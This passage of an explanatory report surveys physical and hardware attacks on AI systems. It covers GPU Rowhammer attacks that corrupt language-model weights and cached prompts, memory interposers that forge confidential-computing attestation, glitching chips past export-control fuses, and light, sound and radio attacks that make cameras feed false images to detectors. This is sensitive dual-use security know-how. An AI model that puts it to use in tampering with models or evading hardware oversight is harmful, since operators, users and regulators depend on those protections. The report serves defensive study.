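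HBM matters most here because the GPUs that run the largest models use it. In laboratory tests cited in *GPUHammer*, HBM2 chips had their first bit flips after about 20,000 activations, but those tests controlled the memory directly rather than through a GPU. The A30, the only HBM card in the GPUThor experiments, showed no bit flips.

Lin and colleagues' claims about the A100 and later data-centre GPUs are therefore inferences. They expect these cards to handle crashes better, because the cards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. They also expect a triple flip to still get past the error correction, which has the same basic limit. Both points seem reasonable, but they matter only if someone can produce the flips. The newest memory types, HBM3 and GDDR7, have additional error correction inside the memory chips. Attacks have overcome similar protection in DDR5,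 the current main memory of ordinary computers, but nobody appears to have done so on a GPU.

### Language-model servers

An attacker might want to change three kinds of data that a language model server keeps in GPU memory: the weights, the program code, and the key-value cache. The cache holds intermediate results for the conversation so far, so the server doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new word.

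Researchers have attacked both weights and code on real hardware, though not always with language models. *GPUBreach* reports copying weights from a running language-model server on the A6000, but testing the altered cuBLAS library only with image classifiers. The same technique should work on language models, which also spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, but the attacker might have to alter a different instruction. The paper also cites an earlier GPU Rowhammer attack that bypassed language models' safeguards.

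These results fill part of a gap in the research on language models. Almalky and colleagues had only simulated their bit flips, so it was unclear whether real memory would allow them. An attacker who controls the page tables no longer depends on whether the memory allows those flips, at least on a vulnerable card.

The key-value cache has had less attention, and *GPUBreach* did not demonstrate an attack on it, but anyone who can write to all of the GPU's memory could change it. The model uses the cache for every later word in a conversation, so a wrong value there would act like a persistent fault until the server deletes the conversation. The fault could affect many users if the server processes a shared opening text, such as the operator's standing instructions, once and reuses the result. Checking the weights would not reveal the change, and it would be hard to investigate afterwards because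 the data is short-lived.

The attacks require running a program on the GPU, so cloud servers vary in how exposed they are. Services that rent out shared GPUs are at risk, as are machines where staff or outside software can run code. If a company runs its own model on its own GPUs and lets customers send only text, those customers have no way to hammer the memory.

### NVIDIA's advice and stronger defences

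NVIDIA responded to *GPUHammer* in July 2025 by advising users to make sure error correction is on for workstation and data-centre products from the Volta generation to Blackwell, and for its Jetson computers, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. CyberInsider reports that the GPUThor team told NVIDIA about their attack in April 2026 and kept it secret until the company published updated guidance in August. The newer notice is the better guide for owners, because the 2025 advice came before anyone had broken error correction on a GPU.

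AMD's *GPUHammer* bulletin similarly states that its error correction for GDDR6 will either fix corrupted data or report it. A typical code does this for one or two bit flips, but the GPUThor result shows why it may not for three. The GPUThor tests did not include AMD cards.

On GDDR6 cards, error correction uses 6.25% of the memory for check bits and slows programs by up to 10%. Some owners leave it off for this reason, and the Toronto group found two cloud providers that left it off by default on A4000 and A6000 cards. Customers cannot follow NVIDIA's advice to turn it on if their provider offers no setting for it.

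Turning on the IOMMU adds little overhead by comparison and blocks the simpler routes from the GPU to main memory. It does not protect the model, which is in the GPU's own memory.

Operators can also watch for an attack on cards with error correction, which count the errors they repair. A sudden rise in the count suggests that somebody is hammering the memory. Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors and that it counts a triple flip as another successful repair. Still, an attacker would normally cause many single flips while searching for a triple one, so an alarm that reacts early should have a good chance of catching the attack.

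NVIDIA could make the takeover harder by changing only its driver. The driver could keep page tables far from the rows that programs can hammer, or place them unpredictably. It could also check every number it receives from the GPU, which would close the route past the IOMMU. These changes would protect the page tables but not a model's weights, which another customer's program could still corrupt directly, as in the original 2025 attack.

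Only better memory would fix the cause. One proposal is to count the activations of every row, so that decoys no longer help the attacker. When a row's count gets too high, access to its neighbours pauses while they get an extra refresh. The standards body for memory chips has already defined such a scheme, called per-row activation counting. A simpler standard, refresh management, gives the memory extra time for refreshes during heavy use. It exists for GDDR6, but Hu and colleagues cite studies in which processors never used it with DDR5 memory that supported it.

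Stronger error-correcting codes could repair several flips at once, but they would use more memory and slow the GPU. The GPU could also store a cryptographic check value with the data, which an attacker cannot match by flipping bits at random. Researchers have designed such checks for page tables in ordinary computers, where the amount of data is small. Extending them to every weight would protect the model too, but a GPU reads its weights so often that the extra work could slow it noticeably. Lin and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured the overhead of most of these hardware defences on a GPU. Confidential computing, which isolates a customer's work from the cloud provider, might also block the attack, but *GPUBreach* lists its effect as unknown.

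The attacks are becoming easier to repeat. The code for GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach is public, and the GPUThor team promised to release its code with the paper, which was due at a conference in The Hague in mid-November 2026. There appear to be no reports of anyone using GPUThor outside a laboratory. Buying a new card won't help people who rely on a rented A4000 or A5000, and the defences inside a memory chip can't be updated after it leaves the factory.

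## Which protections keep hardware from being altered, and do they hold?

A protection can make tampering difficult, leave a trace that somebody may find later, or erase the device's secrets when a sensor detects an intrusion. A delivery robot's computer might have hard resin over its circuits, a numbered seal across the lid, and a switch that deletes the key to the encrypted weights when the lid opens. The resin slows a thief down. The seal could expose a dishonest repairer, but it does nothing against a thief, who won't return the robot. The switch keeps the weights secret but also stops the robot from working, so a saboteur could open the lid just to disable it.

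### Housings, meshes and detectors

Resin can cover a device's circuits, so that an attacker has to grind or dissolve it without breaking the chip. Resin also traps heat, which limits its use on accelerators. Tamper-evident seals are cheap, but a skilled person can lift some of them intact, and they work only if somebody inspects them and knows what the original looked like.

A conductive mesh is a layer of thin, winding tracks around the circuits. A monitoring circuit sends signals through the tracks and erases the keys if the signals change, as they do when a drill cuts one track or joins two. The monitoring circuit needs a battery because the mesh has to work while the device is unplugged in a van or a warehouse. An attacker may be able to pass a fine probe between the tracks or bridge a track before cutting it. A mesh on the top of a chip leaves the back open to an infrared laser, and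 thin tracks do little to block a magnetic pulse. A thick housing can help more against a pulse because it keeps the coil that produces the pulse at a distance.

Some chips generate their key each time they power on instead of storing it, so there is no key to read while the power is off. When a fast memory cell gets power, it settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors, which the manufacturer can neither control nor copy. Most cells settle the same way every time, so the chip can correct the few that vary and turn the pattern into a key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. A chip can also derive its key from the electrical properties of its housing, so that drilling a hole in the housing changes the key. This works without a battery. In both designs, the key exists in ordinary circuits while the device is running, and an attacker may be able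 to read it there.

Detectors respond to the attack itself. A voltage detector compares the supply with a reference, a clock detector compares the clock with an internal oscillator, and a light detector checks for light inside the package, which should always be dark. When a detector reacts, the chip can reset itself or erase its keys. The threshold is hard to choose. An accelerator's supply voltage dips whenever it starts a large computation, so a very sensitive detector would keep restarting a robot in traffic, while a less sensitive one may miss a short glitch. A detector in one corner of the chip may also miss a magnetic pulse in another.

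### What a FIPS 140-3 level guarantees

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a system that store keys and encrypt data. It has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with an ordinary protective coating |
| 2 | An opaque housing or coating, with seals or other evidence of tampering, or locks on removable covers |
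| 3 | A strong housing or hard coating; opening a cover erases unprotected secrets; protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases secrets; automatic protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; documented protection against fault injection |

Only Level 4 requires a defence against the faults that ruin neural networks, and that requirement covers only the certified module. The manufacturer sets the module's boundary, so a robot could contain a Level 3 key-storage chip while its weights sit outside the boundary in ordinary DRAM. A buyer therefore has to check what the certificate covers as well as its level.

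That makes it hard to say which AI hardware meets the standard. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's white paper on its protected data-centre GPUs, does not cover certifications. The higher levels suit small sealed devices, such as the modules that store banks' keys. GPUs and server memory are harder to seal inside an envelope that must have no holes, because a GPU that gives off hundreds of watts needs a heatsink and moving air or liquid, and memory modules sit in sockets so that technicians can replace them.

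### Encrypted memory and signed reports

GPUs can also have secure boot, which lets a device start only signed software. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, a circuit in the chip checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware, and the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. This protects the GPU's software but not the customer's data, so NVIDIA, Intel and AMD add confidential computing, which relies on memory encryption and attestation. It is meant for customers who rent a machine from an operator they don't fully trust.

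Memory encryption on a server's main processor works like this:

1. The processor creates a key, $K$, and never lets it leave the chip.
2. To write a block of data, $P$, to the address $a$, it calculates $C = E_K(a, P)$ and sends only $C$ to the DRAM.
3. To read the block, it fetches $C$ and reverses the calculation.

A person who taps the memory sees only the ciphertext $C$. The address is part of the calculation, so identical data looks different at different addresses. But rewriting the same data at the same address always produces the same $C$, and the processor does not check whether the block it reads is the latest one.

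NVIDIA's encryption of the link between processor and GPU is stronger. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it mixes in a number that changes with every message, so identical messages look different once encrypted. Each message also carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and the receiver keeps its own count of messages, so a replayed message fails the check. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between GPUs, which the eight-GPU Hopper mode leaves unencrypted.

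Main memory lacks these features because the processor would have to store and check a counter and a tag for every block. Intel's earlier protection for PCs offered more. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Attestation lets a distant customer check a machine before sending it anything. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the procedure for a GPU:

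1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses. It keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one.
2. The customer's software sends the GPU a random number, so that an old report can't pass as a new one.
3. The GPU measures its firmware and settings and puts these measurements in a report with the random number. It signs the report with a second key, which it creates at each full reset and certifies with the key in the fuses.
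4. A checking service verifies the signature, follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, and confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them.
5. The service compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware.

The main processor produces a similar report about itself and the software running on it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the session keys only after these checks succeed. From then on, the system is supposed to protect the weights, the users' text and the activations wherever they are.

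A successful check shows that a genuine chip started the expected software, but not who has the machine or whether someone has opened the case.

### A cheap board under the memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit this gap with an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its socket. A fourth followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory | What the interposer does | Cost |
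|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory location | Under €50 |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Makes chosen writes disappear | Low, with no exact figure |

KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, reported the price of the attack. Battering RAM gives an attacker a second route to protected memory, which they can use to read and change its contents.

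WireTap and TEE.fail only listen. Chuang and colleagues used the repetition in the encryption to steal the key with which an Intel processor certifies its attestation reports. The processor signs with a private key, $d$, and a fresh secret number, $k$. For a message with the hash $h$, the signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, where

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

and $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $k$ can calculate the private key from one signature, as $d = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod n$. To produce the signature, the processor first fills a table in memory and then looks up entries according to successive bits of $k$. The interposer records what each entry looks like in encrypted form. When the same encrypted values appear again, they reveal which entries the processor used, and therefore $k$. Nobody has to break the encryption.

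*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of a company that builds on TEEs, puts the attack time at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that had all of Intel's updates and that Intel's own checks rated as fully trustworthy.

With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false report about any computer. This also undermined GPU attestation, although the team did not extract a key from a GPU. A GPU's report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is in its protected mode, but not which computer it is in. The customer relies on the main processor's software to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for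 a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection. An operator who did this could read or change a customer's weights.

DDRop, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), exploits the missing check for old data. The interposer causes an error in a write command and hides the memory's warning, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. When the processor later reads that block of memory, it gets the old contents, which decrypt normally. The team used this to forge attestation reports on Intel machines. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slower memory bus, which an operator might notice. The DDRop interposer runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

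### "Out of scope"

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing out that it had never claimed its server encryption would stop an attacker with physical access, and it did not register the attacks as vulnerabilities. It said that an optional integrity mode on recent processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out a fix because physical attacks are out of scope. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates against a different physical attack that AMD also considers out of scope. AMD may have made this exception because new firmware could help in that case, whereas Intel has said that an update cannot change the encryption circuits in existing processors.

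NVIDIA's position is harder to reconcile with the attacks. Its white papers exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", but they list interposers on the DDR memory bus among the basic attacks that must not leak data or code. The H100 GPU has some protection because its memory is in the same package as the processor, with no socket for an interposer. For the server's main memory, however, NVIDIA relies on Intel's and AMD's encryption, which both companies say doesn't cover this attack.

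The vendors' argument is reasonable for a large data centre, where an attacker would have to get past guards and identity checks, open a working server, and come back for the data. The argument is much weaker if the customer distrusts the operator. An edge device has no guards, but its memory chips are usually soldered to the board, so an attacker would have to do more than plug in an interposer.

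Some attacks on attestation don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows how an operator can use software alone to forge attestation reports on AMD servers, by diverting some of the security processor's memory traffic to a device the operator controls. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer can verify a genuine server and then end up sending encrypted data to a different, malicious one. He tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

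Better hardware could protect the memory bus. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory modules with their own keys, so that the processor and the module can identify each other and authenticate the data that passes between them. Until such modules are on sale, the practical remedy is to find out who has the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* (2026) suggests that organisations vouch for their machines, and Intel has designed a signed statement of ownership for the same purpose. These measures make attestation depend again on trusting the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

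### Checking the computation itself

Secure boot and attestation check software when it starts. A later fault can make the answer wrong even though the software passed those checks. The *FATCAT* experiments showed this with a robot arm whose encrypted memory did not detect damaged weights. To catch such faults, a device has to check its data and arithmetic while it runs.

The simplest way to detect a fault is to compute everything twice and compare the results, since a transient fault rarely produces the same wrong number both times. But this doubles the work and misses persistent faults, because a damaged weight gives the same wrong answer twice.

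To detect altered weights, the manufacturer calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the originals, and the device recalculates it at intervals and compares the two. An attacker who can write to memory could also replace the stored hash, so it should be kept in protected storage or calculated with a secret key. Each check requires reading every weight, and altered weights can do harm until the next check. Hashing the weights also doesn't detect altered program code or faults in the arithmetic.

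Matrix checksums test the arithmetic at much lower cost than repeating it. Suppose each row of $A$ holds the activations for one input, and $B$ holds the weights:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

The device can predict the column sums of $AB$ without calculating $AB$. It adds up the columns of $A$, which gives $(4, 6)$, and multiplies the result by $B$:

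$$(4 \cdot 5 + 6 \cdot 7, \;\; 4 \cdot 6 + 6 \cdot 8) = (62, 72)$$

The real columns add up to the same numbers, $19 + 43 = 62$ and $22 + 50 = 72$. If a glitch flips one bit of the 50 and turns it into 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, and the device detects the error.

If a bit flip hits a weight before the computation starts, the check fails to notice. Say the 8 in $B$ has become 0. The accelerator correctly multiplies by the wrong weights and gets

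$$\begin{pmatrix} 19 & 6 \\ 43 & 18 \end{pmatrix}$$

with column sums of 62 and 24. The prediction uses the same damaged $B$, so it is now $(62, \; 4 \cdot 6 + 6 \cdot 0) = (62, 24)$. Everything matches, although the second sum should have been 72.

The remedy is to store the row sums of the undamaged $B$, 11 and 15, when the device is installed. The device can then predict the row sums of $AB$ as $1 \cdot 11 + 2 \cdot 15 = 41$ and $3 \cdot 11 + 4 \cdot 15 = 93$. With the damaged weight, the rows of $AB$ add up to only 25 and 61, so the check catches the fault, and it would also have caught the 58.

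Saved sums also take less computation on an edge device. Multiplying $m$ inputs by an $n \times n$ matrix of weights takes $mn^2$ multiplications. The column check adds $n^2$ more, which is a small increase for a server that processes hundreds of inputs together but doubles the work for a robot that processes one at a time. The check with saved sums adds $mn$, or 0.1% of the multiplications if $n$ is 1,000.

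The check misses errors that cancel out, and an attacker who can set every weight freely, as in the *GPUBreach* attack, could choose weights that keep the sums the same. The check also has to tolerate small differences, because floating-point results vary slightly with rounding. It covers only multiplication, so it would have missed the clock glitch in *Precision Strike*, which hit the step that picks the highest score.

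*An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* describes a research chip with such protection built in. Small cryptographic circuits check the model for errors. They also detect clock glitches and magnetic pulses, because a disturbance that corrupts the network's arithmetic is likely to disrupt these circuits too. They add 5.9% to the chip's area, much less than duplicating the accelerator would, and have a negligible effect on accuracy, but the approach is only a demonstration so far. A device also needs a planned response to an alarm. It can repeat the computation after a transient fault and reload the weights after a persistent one, but an attacker who keeps firing pulses can still bring it to a halt.

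### When the owner is the adversary

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to get around the rules. A protection on these chips has to work against their owner, who has unlimited time and can afford to break a few for practice. Guards and seals don't help, because the owner controls the building.

*Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes altering a card that NVIDIA sold for cryptocurrency mining. The card contains the same silicon as the A100, but fuses in the chip limit what it can do. Kate used a voltage glitch to set fuses that owners were not supposed to be able to change. The card's memory went from 8 GB to 80 GB, and it ran about 1.2 times as fast as a normal A100. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) had already reported unlocking 64 GB and the full computing speed on the same model. The chip is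 several generations old, and newer ones may resist such attacks better. Still, any export limit that depends on fuses like these would be open to the same kind of attack.

Current US proposals concentrate on finding out where a chip is. In one method, a server sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs it and replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after a time $t$ limits the distance:

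$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through optical fibre. The owner can delay a reply but not speed it up, so the chip can't appear nearer than it is. But if the owner extracts the chip's signing key, an accomplice near the server can answer while the chip works in another country. TEE.fail extracted such a key from a server processor for under $1,000, though nobody has shown this on a current NVIDIA GPU.

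Within a year of becoming law, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to ensure that covered chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. This requirement is in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose the type of mechanism, and location signals and periodic inspections would both count. The techniques would have to be feasible on the day the law takes effect, so this requirement would not force anyone to develop more tamper-resistant hardware. By December 8, negotiators had put the act into the annual defence bill, and Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

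Supporters of location verification argue that export controls have little effect if regulators can't tell where the chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes smuggling as large-scale and location verification as a leading proposal for enforcing the rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions about it.

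Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, supports the aim but doubts the details. If inspections come at predictable times, an owner can plan around them by moving chips in and out of the building. She also thinks the deadlines are too long.

The physical attacks are a stronger reason for doubt, but they don't make location checks useless. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract a key from each one, and each attempt could destroy an expensive GPU. Blocking the signals is easier, but a buyer whose chips all stop responding will attract attention. The regulator then has to send someone to check, because a smuggled chip that doesn't respond looks the same as one that is broken or switched off.

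## How can a camera be made to record what is not there?

An attacker can use light, sound or radio waves to make a camera record a false picture, often without opening the camera. Each method exploits a particular step in how the camera takes a picture. Signed software and encrypted memory don't help, because the picture is already false when it leaves the sensor.

### How a sensor turns light into numbers

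Each light-sensitive element of an image sensor is a photodiode. It collects electric charge for a set time, called the exposure, and the camera then converts the charge into a number. In the finished picture, brightness usually runs from 0 to 255.

Each photodiode records only one colour, because a tiny filter over it lets through mainly red, green or blue light. In the most common pattern, one row alternates green and red filters, the next alternates blue and green, and the two rows repeat across the sensor.

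Most cameras use CMOS sensors, which are cheap and need little power, and most CMOS sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows one after another. Suppose each row starts a time $d$ after the row above it and collects light for a time $e$. A flash of length $w$ then reaches about

$$\frac{w + e}{d}$$

rows and leaves the rest untouched. If a camera takes a thirtieth of a second to work through 1,000 rows, $d$ is about 0.033 milliseconds. With an exposure of 0.1 milliseconds, as in bright sunshine, a one-millisecond flash marks about 33 rows and appears as a narrow stripe. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds it marks about 330 rows, a third of the picture.

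### Too much light

The simplest attack is to dazzle the camera. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, model the effect of a laser on each colour of a pixel as

$$p = \min(s + a,\ 255)$$

where $s$ is the brightness of the scene and $a$ is what the laser adds. If a grey road has the value 110 and a white van 220, a laser that adds 150 turns both into 255, and the van disappears. The colour filters do not prevent this, because each lets through a little light of the other colours. A strong enough green laser therefore turns the whole picture white.

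Yan and colleagues produced this effect on a camera board, and they cite earlier work in which strong light disabled a collision-avoidance system. The model then detects no objects. A car can still slow down if its map shows a traffic light at the next junction and its camera detects none.

Weaker light can instead add a shape to the image. Part of a bright beam reflects between the surfaces of a lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor, an effect called lens flare. *GhostImage* (2020) describes using a projector to turn this flare into patterns that fool an image classifier. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) combines the flare with the camera's automatic exposure to create false objects or alter real ones. According to Yan and colleagues, attacks with projected light had worked only from a few metres away.

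### Stripes and false colours

A light that flickers quickly enough looks steady to people, but a camera with a rolling shutter records it as stripes, as *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes for a pulsed laser. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021) used flickering light to make a classifier mislabel objects. It reports that the attacker can produce only translucent stripes in a few colours, and that these move around the picture if the flicker is not synchronised with the camera.

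*Rolling Colors* applied the idea to traffic lights. The team shone a pulsed laser into a camera so that a red or green stripe covered the whole traffic light in the picture. A stripe that covered only part of the traffic light often stopped the software from finding it. The laser can only add light, so a green stripe over a red lamp gives a mixture of red and green, which the software has to classify.

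The team tested two recognition systems, one from Baidu's open self-driving software Apollo and one built for a competition run by the company Nexar. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the intended wrong colour.

| Test | Red taken for green | Green taken for red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes on street photographs, Apollo | 18 | 34 |
| Real laser and traffic light on a rooftop, Apollo | 20 | 42 |
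| Real laser and traffic light on a rooftop, Nexar | 21 | 66 |
| Attacker at the roadside, camera in a moving car, Apollo | 42 | 18 |

The simulation used the best laser setting for each photograph. The rooftop test used five cameras, and many of the failed attempts still prevented the software from detecting the traffic light. Apollo found no usable traffic light in about a third of all attempts. The roadside test, in an enclosed field, included only 38 attempts on a red light and 50 on a green one, so the reversal in the last row may be partly due to chance.

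The team replayed their best results in a driving simulator, not on a real self-driving car. In the simulator, Apollo braked or moved off within half a second of a change in the reported colour. In some runs the simulated car drove through a red light and hit other traffic. Lidar could not have corrected the mistake, because it does not measure the colour of a lamp.

Later work aimed light at the scene instead of the camera. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used coloured pulses of light to put stripes on road signs, which the software still found but misread. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reviews a method in which the attacker points a laser at a traffic light from up to 25 metres away. Infrared light can add colour that drivers cannot see, and researchers have used it in the laboratory to make software misread stop and speed-limit signs.

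### Sound and the image stabiliser

Many cameras measure their own movement with a gyroscope and shift the lens or the picture the other way to keep the image sharp. The gyroscope contains a tiny weight on springs. Sound at the weight's natural frequency makes it swing, so the gyroscope registers a movement that isn't happening, and the stabiliser blurs the picture by correcting for that movement.

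Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, worked out how much blur to expect. If the gyroscope falsely reports that the camera is rolling at a rate $\omega$, the picture smears through an angle

$$\beta = \omega T$$

during an exposure of length $T$. At half a radian per second and a hundredth of a second, a point 600 pixels from the centre smears over 3 pixels. At a thirtieth of a second it smears over 10.

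Blur can create false objects as well as hide real ones, because it changes outlines and mixes neighbouring colours, producing shapes that sometimes resemble other objects. In simulation, Ji and colleagues could hide every object they tried from five detectors. They could create a chosen kind of object in only 17% to 46% of pictures, depending on the detector and the set of photographs.

They then mounted a phone in a car, placed an ultrasonic speaker about 10 centimetres from it and drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h. An object detector missed the chosen object in 98% of the frames, detected a chosen object that was not there in 44% and mislabelled a real one in 43%. These averages come from four five-second videos per goal. A false bus at a crossroads appeared in 76% of frames, but a false truck in a city lane appeared in only 17%. The speaker could also disturb the gyroscope as intended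 from 1.1 metres away, though greater distances took more power. The team did not test a car's built-in camera. A follow-up, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors*, extends the attack to software that finds lane markings.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) simulates the same attack on software that follows objects through a video, and explains why the blur looks unnatural. A vibrating lens moves slowest at the two ends of its swing and spends about 29% of the time in the outermost tenth of its range, so objects get double edges instead of an even smear. The stabiliser's limited travel also limits the shift to roughly 1% to 3% of the picture's width.

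Sound can disrupt a camera even if it has no stabiliser. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) used low audible notes to shake a webcam without one, probably by moving its loosely held autofocus lens. The webcam filmed 100 photographs on a monitor while a recent detector, YOLO11, looked for objects. At the most disruptive notes, YOLO11's detection rate fell by nearly 10%. It missed bowls and a cup, and labelled part of a road as a person. The team presents the attack as long-range because low notes travel further than ultrasound, but they had fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so the experiment did not test whether the attack works at a distance.

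The strongest recent result is an attack that changes where a camera points. Drones carry their cameras on a gimbal, a motorised mount that relies on a gyroscope. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used sound to make the gimbal drift while a drone was following a person or vehicle. Tracking software relies on its target moving smoothly from one frame to the next, so a well-timed drift can make it follow a different target nearby. In simulation, the software switched to the wrong target in 75% of trials and lost the target in another 19%. The attack had an overall success rate of 95.5% in bench and flight tests on a commercial drone.

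In this case each picture is accurate, and only the camera's direction is wrong. The main version of the attack also takes a lot of preparation, because the attacker must attach a small vibrating device to the drone beforehand, perhaps while posing as a technician, and track the drone and both targets throughout. Li and colleagues suggest using long-range ultrasound to avoid touching the drone.

### Radio waves in the wiring

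A strong radio signal can induce a voltage in the cable between a sensor and its processor and corrupt the data on the way.

In 2023, Jiang, Ji and colleagues, in *GlitchHiker*, used this to put stripes into the pictures of eight off-the-shelf camera systems, and could control the stripes' position, width and number. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, explain why the stripes are usually purple:

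1. The sensor sends each row of the picture as a separate packet. If interference damages a packet, the processor discards it and moves the next row up into the gap.
2. The processor still expects the original order of colour filters. Where it expects a green-red row, it now gets a blue-green one, and the reverse in the row below.
3. It therefore reads green brightness as red in one row and as blue in the next. Red and blue together look purple.
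4. The error continues down the picture until a second lost row brings the pattern back into step, which ends the stripe.

The same paper collects the results of earlier attacks. *GlitchHiker* fooled object detectors in 81% to 99% of pictures and face recognition in 70% to 84%. An attack on vision-language-action models, which control robots, had success rates from 0.8% to 84%.

A different disturbance affects the brightness values themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, produced translucent red, green and blue bands without losing any rows. They placed an antenna about 5 centimetres from the cable of a small CMOS camera while it filmed 93 street scenes on a screen. The share of people, vehicles and traffic lights found by four versions of the YOLO detector fell from 71–77% to 51–61%. Two detectors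 with other designs lost much less. Faster R-CNN fell from 74.2% to 73.5%, and DETR from 74.5% to 70.2%.

The camera and cable were exposed in that experiment, but in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) attacked an unopened Samsung phone by placing a wire loop 0 to 3 centimetres from its front camera. The phone filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, with and without interference. The interference added faint vertical bars to the pictures. They then ran seven face-recognition models on the results, setting each model to mistake one pair of strangers in 1,000 for the same person. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model failed to recognise that two frames showed the same person.

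| Model | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.7 | 100 |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0 | 22 |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| SFace | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| VGG-Face | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| buffalo_l | 0 | 0 |
| antelopev2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first two rows show a clear effect. The three small increases are well within the variation between samples, and at a looser setting GhostFaceNet made slightly fewer errors with interference than without. DINOv3 is a general-purpose image model, so its collapse may matter less for phones than VeriLook's failure with 11 of the 50 people.

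Fitzsimmons and Czajka credit the resistance of the last two models to ArcFace, a training method that pushes a model's representations of different people's faces further apart. But GhostFaceNet uses ArcFace too. They attribute its errors to its small size, and the other two models' resistance could equally be due to their larger size. The test also compared frames from the same short clip. A real lock compares a new picture with one stored earlier, normally taken without interference, so its error rate could be quite different.

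Being accepted as somebody else is more serious than being rejected, because it can give an intruder access. At the loosest setting, 96% of disturbed identities passed as another person in VGG-Face. But that setting accepts one stranger in 20 even without interference, so somebody compared with 49 other people would get two or three false matches on average. The paper gives no equivalent figure for undisturbed pictures. It also describes its attack as the first of this kind on face recognition, though *GlitchHiker* had reported one three years earlier.

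### A blinded model or a chosen false object

Almost any strong disturbance can make a model miss objects. Some also cause false detections by accident, as when YOLO11 detected a person on an empty road. Making a model detect a particular object in a particular place is much harder, because the attacker has to control the shape of the disturbance as well as its strength.

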